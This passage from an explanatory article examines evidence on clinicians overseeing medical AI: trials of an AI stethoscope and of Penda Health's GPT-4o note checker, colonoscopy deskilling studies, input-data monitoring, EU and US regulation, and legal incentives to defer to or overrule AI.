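The main outcome, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses over 12 months, was 0.94 times as high in the AI practices as in the others (confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), so there was no sign of a benefit. Doctors had used the device in only 12,725 examinations, covering at most 1.8% of registered patients. The British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds* reports that 70% of the practices had stopped using it or used it infrequently by the end of the year. One of the researchers told Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, that the device added steps to consultations and did not connect well with the practices' electronic records.

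The results looked much better in a second, per-protocol analysis, which counted only patients who had the examination. Heart failure diagnoses were 2.33 times as frequent in these patients as in similar patients from the other practices. The ratio was 3.45 for atrial fibrillation and 1.92 for valve disease. The low use could explain why the two analyses differed. If the examined patients were at average risk, increasing their heart failure diagnoses 2.33-fold would raise a practice's total by only about 2.4%, too little for the trial to measure reliably.

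But the per-protocol result is weaker evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned practices, not examinations. Doctors are more likely to use a heart device when a patient is breathless or has palpitations. Suppose 4% of breathless patients are diagnosed with heart failure within a year, compared with 1% of everyone who sees a doctor. If doctors examined only breathless patients, the diagnosis rate among examined patients would be four times the overall rate even if the device gave random answers. The researchers tried to correct for this by comparing similar patients, but they could match them only on what the records contained.

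Thomas Lumley, a biostatistician, points out in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) that the comparison patients needed only one face-to-face consultation, whether or not a doctor listened to their heart. The researchers could link only about half of the examined patients to their records. News reports in August 2025 presented the per-protocol figures as a success, months before the journal published the main result.

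The trial's outcomes covered diagnoses, the device's accuracy, how much doctors used it and what discouraged them from using it. They did not include the quality of the recordings, so the trial can't show whether doctors noticed when rubbing or muscle noise had spoiled a recording.

### An AI that checks the clinician

Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, had a language model check its clinicians, reversing the usual arrangement. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. As the officer types, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the notes in the background and shows a green signal if it finds no problem, yellow with advice if it finds a small one, and red if it finds a critical one.

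Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold, but the AI tool displayed a yellow box prompting her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The AI helped by prompting her to collect information not yet in the record. If somebody had mistyped the boy's heart rate as normal, the tool might not have prompted her.

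*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without the AI tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and symptoms that did not go away. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

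News coverage described this as a 23% decrease, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the AI. The adjustment could reverse the direction of the result because the two groups were split unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 329 of the 353 patients saw an officer with the AI, while at another only 90 of 675 did. Adjusting for this imbalance is reasonable, but a result that depends on the adjustment needs to be confirmed in a larger trial. One of the researchers estimated that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

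The AI did improve the notes. Kenyan physicians graded 2,000 of the officers' notes, and the odds of an adequate diagnosis, treatment plan and level of detail were each about 70% higher with the AI. Of the three trials, this one came closest to measuring data quality. But the physicians did not examine the patients, so a complete and sensible note could still contain the wrong temperature.

The trial also recorded how clinicians responded to warnings in ordinary work. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 of the AI's responses as safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers judged the officer's decision justified in only 284 cases. Of the 716 unjustified decisions, at most 42 involved unsafe or inappropriate advice, so at least 674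 were made when the advice was safe or neutral.

Like the dermatologists who ignored most of an AI's correct advice, these officers erred mainly by not using good recommendations. Some may have had reasons the notes didn't record, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test. In the NPR report carried by Michigan Public, Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour and that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time.

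GPT-4o was already an old model when the results appeared in 2026, and a newer one might give better advice. Better advice alone would not help much if officers still followed it only in part.

### Whether the skill fades

A clinician can catch what a model misses only if they can still do the task without it. During a colonoscopy, doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and many now have software that marks suspected growths on the live video. According to a review of 44 trials cited by Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients when they used the software and 36.7% when they did not.

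Zhou mainly discusses a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres, which measured how the same doctors performed without the software. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced the software, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4%). The fall was 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

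The study was observational, so something other than the software may have caused the fall. Zhou notes that the two groups of patients differed and that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. The later group included more men, who have adenomas more often. This should have raised the detection rate slightly, which makes the result look stronger. However, the average number of adenomas per patient did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

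In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas without having lost any skill. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits. The difference doesn't matter to a patient whose adenoma is missed, but it affects the remedy, because a manager can correct a habit faster than a doctor can relearn a skill.

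van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, object to treating the fall as a reason to abandon AI. They distinguish automation bias from "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise a task less because a tool does it reliably and pay more attention to other tasks. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that staff need when the tool fails. They recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues call their own study hypothesis-generating. They also suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the software's benefit if it had weakened the doctors in the comparison groups.

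Other studies have not found the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after they lost it. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table compares the two studies' results from colonoscopies done without the software. The Polish study counted patients with an adenoma, and the Norwegian one counted patients with any polyp of at least 5 mm.

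| Doctors | Before the software | Afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced doctors, Poland | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced doctors, Norway | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors, Norway | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian change was significant. For the less experienced doctors, nearly all the apparent gain disappeared once the researchers took account of which doctor had performed each colonoscopy. Three of these doctors performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each after losing the software. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, so the study can't rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one.

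At a Japanese hospital, half the examination rooms had adenoma-detection software, so doctors regularly worked both with and without it. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, compared 4,712 patients over three years and found no decline in detection in the rooms without the software. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas seemed to improve in those rooms. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers acknowledge that only larger and longer studies can settle whether the software helps patients. Switching between rooms resembles the AI-off practice that van de Sande and colleagues recommend, and may be one reason the doctors kept their skill.

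The evidence for lasting deskilling is therefore weak. Oversight depends on doctors' ability to notice growths when the software fails on a poor image, for example because the bowel is not clean. None of these studies tested whether doctors who are used to the software are better or worse at this.

### Monitoring the data as well as the decisions

Clinicians need more than individual skill to detect some faults. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Epic's sepsis alert missed two-thirds of sepsis cases across 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the model before anyone tested it independently. The review argues that clinicians could not have been expected to discover these failures, because they see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge from them how a model performs across a population.

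Problems can also appear when a well-tested model moves to a new place. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography AI on 115,973 stored mammograms from the National Health Service. The AI detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist, at a slightly lower specificity. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without letting it affect care. They had to reset the threshold for flagging a mammogram because the new data differed so much from the old. They conclude that hospitals using the AI will have to monitor it continuously.

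The most direct way to monitor a model is to compare its predictions with what later happened to the patients, which can take years for breast cancer. Checks on the input data can work much faster and can reveal faults that no doctor could see in a single patient.

Suppose a hospital has 20 thermometers and takes 1,000 temperatures a day, with a standard deviation of 0.6 °C between readings. One thermometer starts to read 0.5 °C too low. It produces about 50 readings a day, and chance typically moves the average of 50 readings by 0.6/√50 = 0.085 °C, so a drop of 0.5 °C stands out on the first day. The average of all 1,000 readings falls by only 0.025 °C, which is hardly more than the 0.019 °C that chance typically causes. The hospital would therefore catch the fault only if its software records which thermometer took each reading. The software would also have to compare each thermometer with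 its own past readings, because patients on a surgical ward have different temperatures from those in an emergency department.

A larger random error leaves the average unchanged but widens the spread, so the software has to track both. It should also track empty fields, the hours since each value was last measured, and suspiciously common values. In Oxford, counting common values would have shown which wards entered 36.0 °C most often. These checks find faults that affect many patients but would miss a single swapped blood sample.

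A hospital has to measure some patients twice to learn how often ordinary values are wrong. If a second nurse took the temperature of 100 randomly chosen patients each month and found 12 recorded values clearly wrong, the hospital would know that its error rate was roughly 6% to 20%. It could also run its model on both sets of values and count the predictions that changed. This would take a few hours of a nurse's time and provide the information the three trials lack.

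Hospitals can also monitor clinicians' decisions. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes tracking how often clinicians override a model as a safety indicator, though this indicator still needs testing. A sudden rise could mean that the model or its data have deteriorated. A slow fall is harder to interpret, because the model may have improved or clinicians may have stopped checking it. Asking clinicians to judge a random sample of patients without the model would help distinguish these two explanations.

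Monitoring is of little use unless someone is assigned to respond to it and has the authority to switch the model off, as the Michigan hospital did with its sepsis alert.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI, which includes most AI in medical devices. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

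Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. A developer could hardly meet this requirement for a hospital model without testing it on noisy patient data, though the article does not specify how much noise a model must tolerate. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also make sure any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

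As adopted, the Act applies these requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year, to 2 August 2028.

The main weakness of Article 14 is that it requires the means of oversight but not evidence that oversight works. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment could disregard the AI at any time, but most did not notice that it had become less reliable. Awareness may not be enough either. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received correct ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

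In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images or signals, so an AI for mammograms or heart sounds falls under the FDA's rules for devices. A tool that comments on typed notes, like the one at Penda, might be exempt.

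Software can pass this test and still mislead a clinician when the data are wrong. Suppose a program puts the 62-year-old woman's risk at 31% and lists a normal temperature among the reasons. The doctor can review every step and find that the conclusion follows from the record, but she has a fever that the record doesn't show. The FDA has recommended that such software also flag missing, corrupted or unexpected input values, which would catch an empty field or an impossible number. It would not catch the 36.0 °C in her record because that is a plausible temperature, so the doctor would have to touch her forehead or take her temperature again to detect the fever.

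### Liability and the incentive to disagree

The rules depend on clinicians acting when they suspect an error, but a clinician may also consider which decision is easier to defend in court. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that negligence means departing from customary care, and that no custom yet exists for medical AI. Doctors could therefore be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. The review cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence cases for the English health service, has begun to receive claims in which AI may have played a part.

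The computer scientist Allan Tucker argues in the Science Media Centre's collection that doctors may find it less risky simply to agree with an AI, because they might have to defend overruling it if something went wrong. A simple model shows how this could affect decisions. Let p be the probability, in the doctor's judgement, that the AI is wrong about a patient. Let F be the legal cost to the doctor of following wrong advice, and O the cost of overruling correct advice. A doctor who wanted only to minimise the expected legal cost would overrule the AI when:

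p × F > (1 − p) × O, or p > O / (O + F)

If overruling correct advice and following wrong advice are equally bad for the doctor, the doctor overrules the AI whenever it is more likely wrong than right. If the two mistakes also harm patients equally, this is the best rule for patients, and it matches the condition that Campagner and colleagues proved for a team to do better than its members. If overruling correct advice is twice as bad for the doctor, the doctor needs to be at least 67% sure that the AI is wrong. A doctor who is only 60% sure would then follow the prediction, and the hospital would lose many of the corrections that justify having a clinician check the model.

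Penalizing doctors more for wrongly agreeing with the AI than for wrongly overruling it would not solve the problem. If the penalty for wrong agreement (F) were twice the penalty for wrong overruling (O), doctors would overrule the AI whenever they were more than 33% sure it was wrong, and most of the overrulings near that threshold would be mistakes. At Penda, where clinicians already ignored much good advice, this would make matters worse.

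Doctors can reduce both risks by recording why they agreed or disagreed with the AI. The opinion article advises clinicians to be able to justify their decision on grounds other than the AI's recommendation. With noisy data, the best justification is often a new measurement. A doctor who writes only that the woman "looks unwell" has a weak defence if the AI was right. If the doctor retakes her temperature and records 38.4 °C, the entry explains the disagreement and corrects the error, and the network can recalculate her risk from the correct temperature.
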